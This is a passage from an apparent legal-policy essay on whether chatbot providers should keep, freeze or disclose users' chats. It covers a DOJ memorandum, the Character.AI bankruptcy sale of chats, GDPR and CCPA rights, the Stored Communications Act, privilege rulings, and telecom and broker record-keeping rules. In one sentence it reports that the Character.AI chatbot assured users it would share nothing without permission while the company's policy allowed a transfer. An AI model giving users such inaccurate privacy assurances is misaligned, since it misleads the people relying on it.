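On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum telling federal prosecutors how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. It does not order US companies to keep records, but it gives them a new reason to do so. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did. The account should also cover the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people around the system, much of which no transcript would contain.

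Under the memorandum, prosecutors should examine whether a company's choice of zero data retention (ZDR) was reasonable given the risks of the work, and whether the company kept other evidence. According to Robinson, the sample questions also include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

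A pharmacy that used ZDR to protect its patients but kept its own secure logs should be able to justify that choice. This would be much harder for a pharmacy whose agent could change prescriptions and which had arranged for nobody to keep any records. Cases in between will be more difficult to judge, such as a company that deletes records because it believes privacy law requires it to. Robinson lists the treatment of these companies among the things to watch.

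The guidance has limited legal force. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes its statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and notes that it does not require any particular record-keeping procedure. Poor records would not prove a crime, and prosecutors may credit a sensible compliance programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. But a company's programme can influence whether prosecutors charge it, and no company knows in advance which of its AI systems they will ask about, so cautious companies will probably keep more records. The Department of Justice (2026) says the guidance is meant to make its assessments predictable, but companies won't know how much logging prosecutors consider reasonable until there have been some actual cases.

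The woman in the medicine case would benefit only indirectly, because her claim is civil and prosecutors are unlikely to investigate a single bad answer about tablets. But if the memorandum had led the pharmacy to keep fuller logs, her lawyer could ask the court to make it hand over the part that concerned her.

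## What does privacy law allow companies to keep and disclose?

A company that keeps fuller logs to satisfy prosecutors also has more user data to leak or sell. Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and offered its Character.AI platform for sale, including saved chats from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of which belong to minors. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, the archive became the main asset left for creditors, with the company's engineers and some of its intellectual property going to Disney. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The data for sale also included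 IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

Users had some reason to think their chats would never be sold. When they asked whether the chats were private, the chatbot told them it would share nothing without their permission. The privacy policy allowed a transfer if somebody bought the company, but the company had updated that policy on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, gave these details in a filing and called the policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

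US bankruptcy law restricts a sale of personal data if the company's own policy promised not to pass it on. A court can then approve a sale that departs from the policy only if a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed and nobody has shown that the sale would break other laws. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, state attorneys general had been asking for protections since 14 October (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). By 18 November the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to the state of Oregon's account (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026).

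The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. It was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without new consent, and a finding that the buyer was not liable for users' earlier conversations. On 24 November, 42 attorneys general announced their opposition. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, they argued that state law barred the sale, and that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

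The terms have since improved. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and no accounts of users under 18 will transfer. The company says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and users will keep their chat histories. Even if the brand, apps and models were worth nothing, the price would be only about $1.70 per remaining US account. The court was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

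Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", in a remark reprinted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. That seems too strong here, since the states won an ombudsman and the deal no longer includes minors' data. But the announcement does not cover whether the bankrupt company will keep or erase the minors' chats. At least seven families have sued over suicides or mental health harms, and if nobody preserves the chats, a parent who makes a claim next year may find no log.

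### Contractors and police

Constantin reported in September 2026 that OpenAI pays contractors to read users' chats (*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). That month, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The suit will probably depend heavily on what OpenAI told its users. Even if OpenAI wins, many people who typed something intimate into ChatGPT presumably didn't expect a contractor to read it.

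Police can also use a text to identify its author. Forbes reported in October 2025 that investigators had used a warrant to seek data from OpenAI about a ChatGPT user suspected of running child abuse websites. The suspect had shared some of his prompts with an undercover agent, and investigators used them to describe the account they wanted. Few people would object to that search, but the same method would work on a leaked prompt about an abortion or a protest. Any system that can match a text to an account therefore needs strict limits on who can use it.

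### What the GDPR requires after a deletion

If the woman in the medicine case lives in Ireland, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to her chat. Under Article 6, the provider needs a lawful basis for everything it does with her data. While she is using the chatbot, that basis can be their contract, since the provider has to process her question to answer it. The contract mostly stops being a basis when she deletes the chat on 10 March. To keep a copy until 9 April, the provider would probably rely on its "legitimate interests" in security, which it has to weigh against her privacy.

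Her question about a medicine is probably also health data, for which Article 9 requires a further justification, such as explicit consent. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU Court of Justice held that even an online order for a non-prescription medicine can count as health data. A question that mentions a kidney complaint is a clearer case.

Three principles in Article 5 then limit what the provider can do:

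- Purpose limitation: a copy kept for security can't become training data merely because it is convenient.
- Data minimisation: if the time and account are enough for the purpose, the provider shouldn't keep the text.
- Storage limitation: it must delete the data, or stop it from identifying her, once the purpose no longer requires it.

Article 17 gives her the right to have her data erased when the provider no longer needs it or she withdraws the consent the provider relied on. The provider normally has a month to act, so erasing the chat by 9 April would be on time. Article 17(3)(e) exempts data necessary for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". If she had complained on 1 April, the provider could have refused to erase the chat, even if she insisted.

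A US court order doesn't automatically give a company a lawful basis under the GDPR for keeping personal data. The GDPR lets companies process data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. If OpenAI had kept Irish users' deleted chats under the order in the New York Times case, it would have needed another basis, such as its legitimate interest in defending itself.

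### Can "someone may sue one day" justify keeping everything?

The exception for legal claims can apply before anyone has sued. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies a very similar law, accepts in its guidance that organisations may need to keep information to defend possible future claims, and should delete it once a claim can no longer arise. Companies keep contracts and invoices for years for this reason. A provider could make the same argument for keeping chats for two or three years, especially now that families have sued over chats.

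Under the Court of Justice's test for legitimate interests, the interest must be real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the person whose data is processed must not outweigh it. In *TK v Asociaţia de Proprietari* (2019), a resident objected to cameras in the shared parts of a block of flats. The court said that the interest must be "present and effective" and not hypothetical, and that earlier burglaries in the building met that requirement. But it told the national court to consider whether less surveillance would be enough, for example running the cameras only at night.

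A chatbot provider would probably pass the first part, because lawsuits show that its concern is real, as the burglaries did for the flats. The second would be much harder. The provider could keep metadata without the text, stop a deletion when somebody complains, or give each user a copy that she can later prove is genuine. Each of these is less intrusive than keeping every chat, and the provider would have to explain why none of them is good enough.

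The third part is even worse for the provider. Even if one in 100,000 people who ask ChatGPT about their health later made a claim, which seems high, the provider would store 99,999 people's questions for every one person's that a court needed. Most of those people gain nothing from the storage, and some had deleted their chats. The court has also been hostile to blanket retention of telecom data, although those cases concern retention that governments require.

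Keeping every deleted chat for two years would very likely break the GDPR, but keeping one chat after a complaint is almost certainly lawful. A provider would have a decent argument for keeping a minimal record of each deleted chat, such as its date and model version, if it prevented that record from being used for anything else.

### Freezing one chat, or getting a copy

Article 18(1)(c) of the GDPR also lets a person require a company to keep data it no longer needs if she needs the data for a legal claim. The company may then store the data but, without her consent, can use it only for legal claims and a few other protective purposes. She could therefore have had her chat preserved without letting the provider train on it.

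In the medicine case, she could have used this right until 9 April. But Article 18 requires her to need the data for a claim, and on 10 March she didn't know she had one. If a cautious person asked for a freeze on every health question just in case, the provider might refuse. But the GDPR doesn't stop a provider from offering a freeze voluntarily, with a second button beside "delete" that locks a chat for two years.

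Article 15 of the GDPR gives a user the right to a copy of her personal data, whether or not she has a claim in mind. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a dentist had to give a patient a first copy of his dental records free, even though he wanted them to prepare a lawsuit over suspected bad treatment. The right probably covers the chatbot's answers as well as the user's own messages, since the court held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script are the candidate's personal data.

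This right can also fail because of timing. If she had asked for a copy on 11 March, the provider would ordinarily have had until 11 April to reply, two days after it erased the chat. By 20 June, it could only have told her that the text was gone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its guidelines on access that a company with a short retention period should answer before it erases the data. A European Commission proposal of November 2025 would let companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, which could make cases like the dental patient's harder.

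The right to portability in Article 20 of the GDPR entitles the user to a machine-readable file, but only of data that she "provided" to the company. That includes her question but arguably not the chatbot's answer, which she needs to prove, because the provider's system generated it. None of these rights obliges the provider to sign the copy.

### Is a hash of a deleted chat still personal data?

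A provider might try to satisfy everybody by erasing the chat and keeping only its hash. The GDPR still applies to the hash if it relates to a person who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used.

The leading case is *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the agency could match the codes to names. The EU's data protection supervisor said the agency should have told the commenters it would share their comments with Deloitte. The agency replied that Deloitte had received nothing that identified anyone.

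The Court of Justice held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify who wrote them, but they remained personal data for the agency, which had the key. The court also held that the duty to tell people about recipients is judged from the position of whoever collected the data, at the time of collection. So the agency could not avoid that duty because Deloitte saw only codes, and neither could a chatbot company that sends coded chats to contractors.

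In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board had taken a stricter position in its draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, the replacement of identifying details with codes. The draft treated coded data as personal as long as anybody held the information needed to reverse the coding. The ruling eight months later makes that position hard to maintain when the recipient of the data has no access to that information.

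For a hash, the equivalent of the key is the salt, the secret random value mixed in with the text, together with any link to an account. Suppose the provider has erased the woman's chat but kept a salted hash of it:

| Who holds what | Is the hash personal data for the provider? | What could she prove in June? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps the salt and her account number | Yes | The wording, if she kept a copy and the provider cooperates |
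| She keeps the salt and text, and the provider keeps her account number beside the hash | Yes, because the entry is about her account | The wording, and that the chat came from her account |
| She keeps the salt and text, and the provider keeps only the hash | Perhaps not, until she comes forward | The wording, but not whose account it was |
| Everybody has destroyed the salt and the text | Almost certainly not | Nothing |

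Nobody can read a chat from a good salted hash, but a log entry recording that a named account had a chat at 11.40 p.m. on 3 March is still information about that person. To keep its hashes outside the GDPR, a provider also has to remove the link to the account, and then it can no longer use the entry to confirm who was chatting.

The third row is the hardest to classify. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a website's record of a visitor's changing IP address could be personal data, because the website had legal means of getting the visitor's name through the authorities and his internet provider. A chatbot company could argue that it has no comparable way to get the salt from an unknown user's phone. If the user produces the salt in a lawsuit, she identifies herself, and the company then has to treat the hash as hers. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company need not collect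 extra data just to identify people, but they regain their rights if they supply the missing information.

An unsalted hash is much riskier, even without an account number. Anybody with a leaked copy of the chat can hash it to confirm that it is genuine, and can check guesses at short messages the same way. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on blockchains (2025) advise against putting personal data on a public ledger in plain or simply hashed form, because nobody can later delete it. They are more favourable to commitments whose secret and original text are stored off the ledger, since destroying both leaves a value that nobody can connect to a person.

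Even where a hash is personal data, the provider may be allowed to keep it if it has a lawful basis and sets a time limit. The same three-part test would apply, but the balance favours keeping a hash far more than keeping the full text, because a thief who stole the hashes would learn very little from them. If the woman asked the provider to delete the hash as well, the provider could cite the exception for legal claims with some chance of success.

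### California's deletion right

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers pharmacies and insurers but not ordinary consumer chatbots. The closest US law to the GDPR is California's Consumer Privacy Act, which lets residents ask larger businesses to delete personal information collected from them. The business has 45 days to respond, with a possible 45-day extension.

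The exceptions are broader than in Europe. A business can keep information it reasonably needs for security, fixing errors, or internal uses its customers would expect. The act also doesn't restrict a company's ability to exercise or defend legal claims. As with portability in Europe, the right to deletion covers only what the business collected from the consumer, so a provider could argue that it need not delete the chatbot's answers. The large providers promise to delete the whole chat anyway.

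The act does limit retention to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes the company has disclosed. A provider that announced a two-year archive for disputes would therefore find it easier to justify in California than in Ireland, although a regulator could still call the archive disproportionate. California has no clear equivalent of the right to freeze data, so the woman would have to write to the provider threatening a claim and rely on its duty to preserve evidence.

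California's definition of a "sale" also excludes data transferred to a buyer who takes over the business in a bankruptcy, as long as the buyer uses it consistently with the act. In the Character.AI deal, the attorneys general's argument about broken promises therefore probably matters more than any argument based on the word "sale". Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the old policy would bind a buyer unless users consented to a change. The states read the contract as leaving the buyer free of that policy, so much depends on what the judge writes into the order.

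### When can a US provider hand over a chat?

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, restricts when companies that carry or store the public's messages can reveal their contents. If it applies to chatbots, a provider generally can't give a conversation to outsiders unless an exception applies. One exception applies when a person who sent or received the message consents, and another applies in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Police usually need a warrant for contents, but a subpoena is enough for basic details such as a subscriber's name.

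The act has no exception for private lawsuits. Courts have generally held that a civil subpoena can't force an email or social media company to produce a user's messages, so the party who wants them has to get them from the account holder. The woman in the medicine case can consent to the release of her own chat, but her consent only permits the provider to release it and doesn't require it to. A court can order production if she sues the provider. The estate of Suzanne Adams is in a weaker position because the chats belonged to her son, who killed her. Massachusetts's highest court held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017) that a dead user's representatives can consent on the user's behalf, but Adams's estate doesn't represent her son.

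The Stored Communications Act was written for email and rented computers, and it fits chatbots badly. It covers two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service" lets users send and receive messages. OpenAI could qualify, but a user's message to ChatGPT goes to OpenAI itself, and courts have held that an online shop doesn't become a communication service merely because customers write to it. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public, which describes a chatbot better. But the act protects the contents only if the provider isn't authorised to access them for purposes beyond storage and processing. A provider that trains on its users' chats, or lets contractors read them to improve the model, may not meet that condition. On this reading, a business account with training switched off could have federal protection that a personal account lacks.

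The production of 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case is hard to reconcile with the view that the act fully covers chatbots, unless OpenAI counts as a recipient of its users' messages and can consent to their disclosure. That reading would leave users with little protection, because the provider could consent to almost any release. If the act doesn't cover chatbots at all, users have to rely on the provider's policy, state law and, against the police, the Constitution.

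The act also gives the government a quick way to save evidence. Under section 2703(f), an official can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while seeking a warrant or other order, and can renew the request for another 90 days. This power would have helped the woman if she had noticed the harm by 9 April, but private individuals don't have it. A letter from her lawyer works only because the provider fears a penalty for losing evidence.

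### *United States v. Heppner*

Most people's chats have no special protection once a court or the police obtain them. Bradley Heppner, a finance executive facing federal fraud charges, used Claude to work through possible defences after he learned he was under investigation. FBI agents found about 31 documents from these sessions when they searched his home. He argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents because he had used information from his lawyers and later sent them the results.

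In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim that attorney-client privilege protected documents he had created with Claude. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect his prompts and disclose them to others, including the government. He also found that the documents were not work product (material prepared for litigation) because Heppner had made them on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

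That same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in which the defendants sought ChatGPT materials from a plaintiff who was representing herself. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool and not a person, and held that using it didn't waive work product protection because the plaintiff had not disclosed anything to her opponent. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California similarly protected prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT before suing.

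These rulings conflict less than they appear to. Attorney-client privilege requires a confidential exchange with a lawyer, so a provider's right to read the chat can defeat it. Work product protection survives disclosure to most outsiders, and it can cover the chats of someone without a lawyer because she prepares her own case. The harder situation is that of a person who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot without being told to. Rakoff's answer may not persuade other courts, because the civil rule on work product also covers material that a party prepares herself.

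In the medicine case, if the woman asks a chatbot in June how to sue, the provider she is about to sue may demand that conversation as evidence of her motives or of what she remembered about the first one. If she uses the same provider's chatbot, the provider already has the conversation on its servers.

### Should there be an "AI privilege"?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats. He thought that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. People ask chatbots medical questions, and someone who fears a subpoena may leave out an important symptom. The teenager R.K.C. probably would not have asked ChatGPT about his father's remark if he had expected Meta's lawyers to read it.

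Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University, opposes the idea in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025). Existing privileges protect relationships with professionals who owe duties to their clients, and a chatbot has no professional licence that could be revoked. A broad privilege would also hide much useful evidence, including chats in which people plan crimes. Lawmakers could partly address this by protecting only requests for medical, legal or emotional help, with an exception for threats, but courts would then have to sort each conversation into protected and unprotected parts.

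The privilege's effect on incident claims would depend mostly on its details. A patient who sues her doctor generally gives up the privilege over the treatment in dispute, and the same rule would let the provider see the rest of the woman's chat about her medicine. If only the user could invoke the privilege, it would do her little harm. If the provider could invoke it too, it could refuse to produce the logs that show what its own model wrote, a strange result for a rule meant to protect users. OpenAI's interest in avoiding expensive demands for its logs is a reason to look carefully at who would hold the privilege.

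A privilege only prevents people from obtaining a chat through legal process or using it as evidence, so it wouldn't stop a contractor from reading the chat or a bankrupt company from selling it.

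## What do the record-keeping rules of telecom and finance teach?

Privacy law makes it hard for a chatbot provider to voluntarily keep everyone's conversations. Lawmakers have ordered telecom and finance companies to keep records of other people's communications, in some cases for decades, so there is some evidence of what such orders achieve and how they go wrong.

| Rule | Who must keep what | How long | Who may see it | Status in early December 2026 |
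|---|---|---|---|---|
| US toll-record rule (47 CFR 42.6) | Phone companies: billing details of toll calls | 18 months | The company, and police with a subpoena | Apparently in force |
| EU Data Retention Directive | Phone and internet companies: who contacted whom, when and from where | 6 to 24 months | National authorities | Void since 2014 |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers: business communications | 3 years | Regulators | In force, under review |
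| MiFID II, Article 16(7) | EU investment firms: calls and messages about trades | 5 years, or 7 if a regulator asks | Regulators, and the client on request | In force |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | US exchanges and brokers: orders and trades in listed shares and options | At least 5 years under the original rule | Regulators | In force, without most customers' names |

### Phone bills

The US rule covers toll calls, which phone companies charge for separately from basic local service. According to FindLaw's *Retention of telephone toll records*, a company must keep the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. The rule does not require companies to record what the callers say.

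If a similar rule had covered the chatbot in the medicine case, the provider could have confirmed in June that somebody used the woman's account on 3 March, and for how long. That would expose a claimant who had never used the service, but it would not show what the chatbot said about the dose.

Chat metadata reveals less than a phone record about whom a person contacted. A phone record can show that somebody called an abortion clinic or a divorce lawyer, whereas a chatbot user always contacts the same company. This difference mostly disappears on a service like Character.AI, where the record could show that a user spent half the night talking to a "therapist" character.

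The toll-record rule remains in force despite several attempts to cut phone regulations. The Electronic Privacy Information Center petitioned for its repeal in 2015, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took comments two years later, including Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Retention of Telephone Toll Records* (2017). The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) repealed 386 rules and requirements, including one that made phone companies keep six months of records on attempted calls to rural areas, but it did not repeal the toll-record rule. The repeals took effect on 15 June 2026, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Finds No Significant Adverse Comments on Direct Final Rule* (2026). The toll-record rule probably covers fewer calls than it used to, because many customers now pay a flat rate.

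The US government and hackers have also obtained phone billing records in bulk. In 2013 a leaked court order showed that the National Security Agency was collecting the records of all calls on Verizon's network every day. Congress ended that programme in 2015. Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records and the agency had to request those for specific people or numbers. In April 2024 hackers stole call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. Most of the records dated from May to October 2022, so they were about 17 to 24 months old when stolen.

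### The directive that the EU's top court struck down

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 went much further than the American rule. Phone and internet companies had to keep data about everyone's calls, messages and connections, including the location of mobile phones, so that the authorities could investigate serious crime. The directive did not cover the content of communications. Each country chose a retention period between 6 and 24 months.

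In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU Court of Justice declared the directive invalid. The judges accepted that the data could help to solve crimes. But they also found that a record of whom people contact, when and from where can reveal their habits, movements and social circles, so the law could go no further than was strictly necessary. They objected to several features:

- It covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime and people whose communications are professionally secret.
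- It set no clear limits on access, and did not require a court or independent body to approve requests first.
- It gave no criteria for choosing between 6 and 24 months.
- It did not guarantee strong security or permanent destruction at the end, or require companies to keep the data in the EU.

A careful lawmaker could fix the last three problems, but the first is built into any rule that makes a provider keep every chat. Chats would make it worse because a chat log is almost all content. The court said that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not let the authorities learn the content of communications.

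Several countries kept their own retention laws after the court struck down the directive. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a case about Swedish and British law, the court held that EU law does not allow governments to require general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. Governments may order retention aimed at particular people, places or periods, and a court or independent body should normally approve access to the data. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court also rejected a German law that required general retention for short periods, ten weeks for traffic data and four for location data. These rulings do not make a provider's own 30-day copy of deleted chats unlawful, because no government orders it. But a law ordering providers to keep everyone's chats would probably breach EU law even if the period was short.

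*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed some exceptions. A government that faces a genuine and serious threat to national security can order general retention for a limited time, subject to independent review. It can also order companies to keep basic customer identity data and, for a limited period, the IP addresses from which people connect. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in 2024, the court let France's anti-piracy authority use retained IP addresses to identify suspected infringers. One condition was that internet companies stored the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's private life. The same reasoning supports storing the times of chats separately from account names and letting a provider's staff join the two only for a specific dispute.

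The European Commission's 2011 evaluation of the directive reported that about 70 percent of the data the authorities requested was at most three months old, and about 90 percent was at most six months old. On those figures, a country that chose 24 months of retention exposed everybody's records for an extra year and a half to serve about a tenth of requests. Older records might still have been decisive in a few hard cases, which these percentages don't measure. Civil claimants also tend to act later than police. Megan Garcia sued about eight months after her son's death, so six months of retention would not have covered her case.

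### Freezing records on request

The main alternative is to let companies delete data on their normal schedule unless somebody has a reason to stop the deletion. US officials already do this with 90-day preservation requests under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act. The requests don't require a judge's approval or any set level of suspicion, and the provider doesn't have to tell the user. The legal scholar Orin Kerr estimates that they preserve hundreds of thousands of accounts a year, and argues that copying someone's account for the government is itself a seizure that needs justification under the Constitution. Providers often copy the whole account, so a request that affects few people can still preserve a lot of data about each of them. With chatbots, it would be better to preserve a single conversation than the whole account.

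European "quick freeze" proposals involve a court. In the version that Germany's justice ministry drafted in 2022, the process had two stages:

1. When the authorities suspect a serious crime, a judge orders the provider to stop deleting the relevant traffic data. The provider keeps the frozen data.
2. If the investigation shows that the data matters, a second order lets the authorities have it.

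The German government collapsed in 2024 before the draft became law. The Court of Justice had approved the general idea in *La Quadrature du Net*, which permits orders for "expedited retention" of data that companies already hold.

Police objected that nobody can freeze data that a company has already deleted, a good objection that applies strongly to chatbots. In the Zhou case, the authorities knew about the chats early because OpenAI contacted the FBI about the threats. But a patient may take weeks to become ill and longer to suspect the chatbot, and by then the company may have deleted the chats.

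We can roughly estimate where a freeze harms privacy by assuming that the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each day all delete their chats immediately.

| Practice | Person-days of deleted chats in storage at any time |
|---|---|
| Keep everything for 18 months, like US toll records | About 22 billion |
| Keep everything for 30 days | 1.2 billion |
| Also freeze one chat in 100,000 for two years | About 0.0003 billion more |

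The freezes add only about 0.02 percent to what a 30-day policy already stores, so a provider can grant them generously, even to people with weak claims, with almost no loss of privacy for everybody else. Keeping all deleted chats longer, so that slower claimants have time to ask, would reduce privacy far more, because doubling the ordinary period to 60 days would add about 4,000 times as much data as all the freezes together.

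### Does the EU's new preservation order cover chatbots?

The e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets the authorities of one EU country send a preservation order directly to a service provider established or represented in another. A judge or prosecutor must issue or approve the order. The provider must preserve the data for 60 days, and the authority can extend this by 30 days. The provider must keep the data longer if the authority confirms that it is asking the provider to hand over the data. The order covers only data that the provider still has when the order arrives.

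EU negotiators settled most of the regulation's text before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its definitions fit chatbots awkwardly. The regulation covers traditional communications services, online services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is "a defining component" of the service.

A chatbot that keeps a searchable history for years plausibly meets the storage condition, because users return to old chats and some use the service as a notebook. A provider could argue that people come for answers and that storage is a convenience. That argument would be stronger for temporary chats, which users can't reopen. Ordinary ChatGPT and Claude histories are probably covered, but a court could decide otherwise. Group chats, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2025, are closer to the first category because people use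 them to write to each other. The regulation excludes financial services, so a bank could argue that an order can't reach the chatbot it runs for its customers.

Coverage would do little to help the woman in the medicine case, because these orders are for criminal proceedings and hers is a civil claim. A suspect or defendant can ask the authorities to issue one, which could help a man accused of arson who thinks the rest of his chat would clear him.

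### What brokers have to keep

In contrast to *Digital Rights Ireland*, finance rules require firms to keep the content of communications. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, requires brokers to retain communications relating to their business. According to SIFMA (2025), the trade association for brokers and investment banks, brokers must keep them for three years and investment advisers, under a separate rule, for five. Regulators can inspect the records, but Rule 17a-4 gives clients no general right to a copy.

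Brokers once had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". In 2022 the SEC kept this as an option and added an audit-trail alternative, as explained in its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*. Under the alternative, staff can change or erase a record, but the system must log the change and be able to recreate the original.

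Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot told a patient to take twelve tablets, and an employee later changed "twelve" to "two" in the log. Unalterable storage would block the edit. An audit trail would allow it but record when it happened and keep the original answer. Neither system helps if the pharmacy never recorded the chat, and both depend on software that the pharmacy or its supplier runs. With brokers, regulators can also inspect the firm, demand its records and compare them with other firms' copies. Chatbot companies have no equivalent inspector, so the same technology would give outsiders less assurance.

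WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) points out that the audit trail covers final records but not drafts that the firm had no duty to keep. In a branching conversation, a chatbot company under a similar rule might treat a regenerated answer as a draft. But the user has read that answer and may have acted on it, so a rule for chatbots would need to cover every answer shown to the user. WilmerHale also notes that firms can identify individuals in the audit trail by codes instead of names, which would suit a chatbot log.

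### Two billion dollars in fines for text messages

The rule failed when bankers moved their conversations to WhatsApp and personal phones, which their employers did not record. The SEC charged more than 100 firms and imposed $2.2 billion in fines, according to Gibson Dunn. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* puts the penalties that began in 2022 at over $1.1 billion, which is about what the SEC imposed in one round that September. The SEC brought its last cases in January 2025, against nine investment advisers and three brokers, according to Nicholson's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*.

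In *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices*, SIFMA complains that these cases punished technical faults rather than misconduct that harmed investors. This is partly fair, since the SEC did not have to show that any message concealed a fraud. But the lack of proven harm is weak evidence that investors were unharmed when the messages that might prove harm are missing.

The industry's better argument is that the rule's unclear scope leads firms to keep too much. Brokers must keep communications about their "business as such", a phrase in the rule since 1961 that, as Sidley notes, nobody has ever defined. Because keeping too little risks a large fine and keeping too much only adds storage costs, a cautious firm keeps nearly everything. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) calls the result "massive over-retention".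 SIFMA wants the rule narrowed and its surveys were small and informal, so the data are weak evidence of the problem's size, but the incentive to over-retain is easy to believe.

The Justice Department's new guidance on AI records could similarly lead companies that use AI to keep surplus records. Unlike a broker's surplus emails, these records would include conversations that users believed they had deleted.

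ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned to propose two recordkeeping rule changes in October. One would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Neither proposal appears to have come out by early December, so the old wording still applies.

Compulsory chatbot logging could push some users to unrecorded services. Many bankers chose a channel that nobody recorded, even though they were well paid, knew about the rule and could lose their jobs for breaking it. Ordinary chatbot users would have no duty to stay on the recorded service. Someone with an embarrassing question could run a downloadable model on a home computer, which leaves no provider log. A strict rule might therefore miss some of the most sensitive conversations while keeping millions of harmless ones.

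### The client's right to the recording

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, is closer to what a chatbot user needs. Under Article 16(7), an investment firm must record phone calls and electronic messages that relate to trades, including those meant to lead to a trade that never happened. It must tell clients beforehand that it records calls, and may not take phone orders from clients it hasn't told. It must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, in a form that prevents anyone from altering or deleting the original. It must also give clients a copy if they request one.

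Suppose a client says she told her broker to sell 100 shares, and the broker sold 1,000. The recording could settle the argument whichever of them is right, and both knew at the time that the call was being recorded. If the chatbot in the medicine case had worked under these terms, the woman could have asked on 20 June for a record of her conversation and received it, more than four and a half years before the retention period ended.

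The rule still leaves the firm in control of the only recording, and a copy from its archive is only as trustworthy as the archive. Like the American rule, Article 16(7) can't stop an employee who is determined to hide a conversation, though firms must take reasonable steps to keep staff from using private phones that the firm can't record.

MiFID II doesn't let clients have a recording erased before the five-year retention period ends. This restriction is easier to defend for an order to sell shares than for a question about an illness. A chatbot provider could offer the right to a copy without compulsory retention, for example by giving users a copy whenever they delete a chat.

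### A market database without the names

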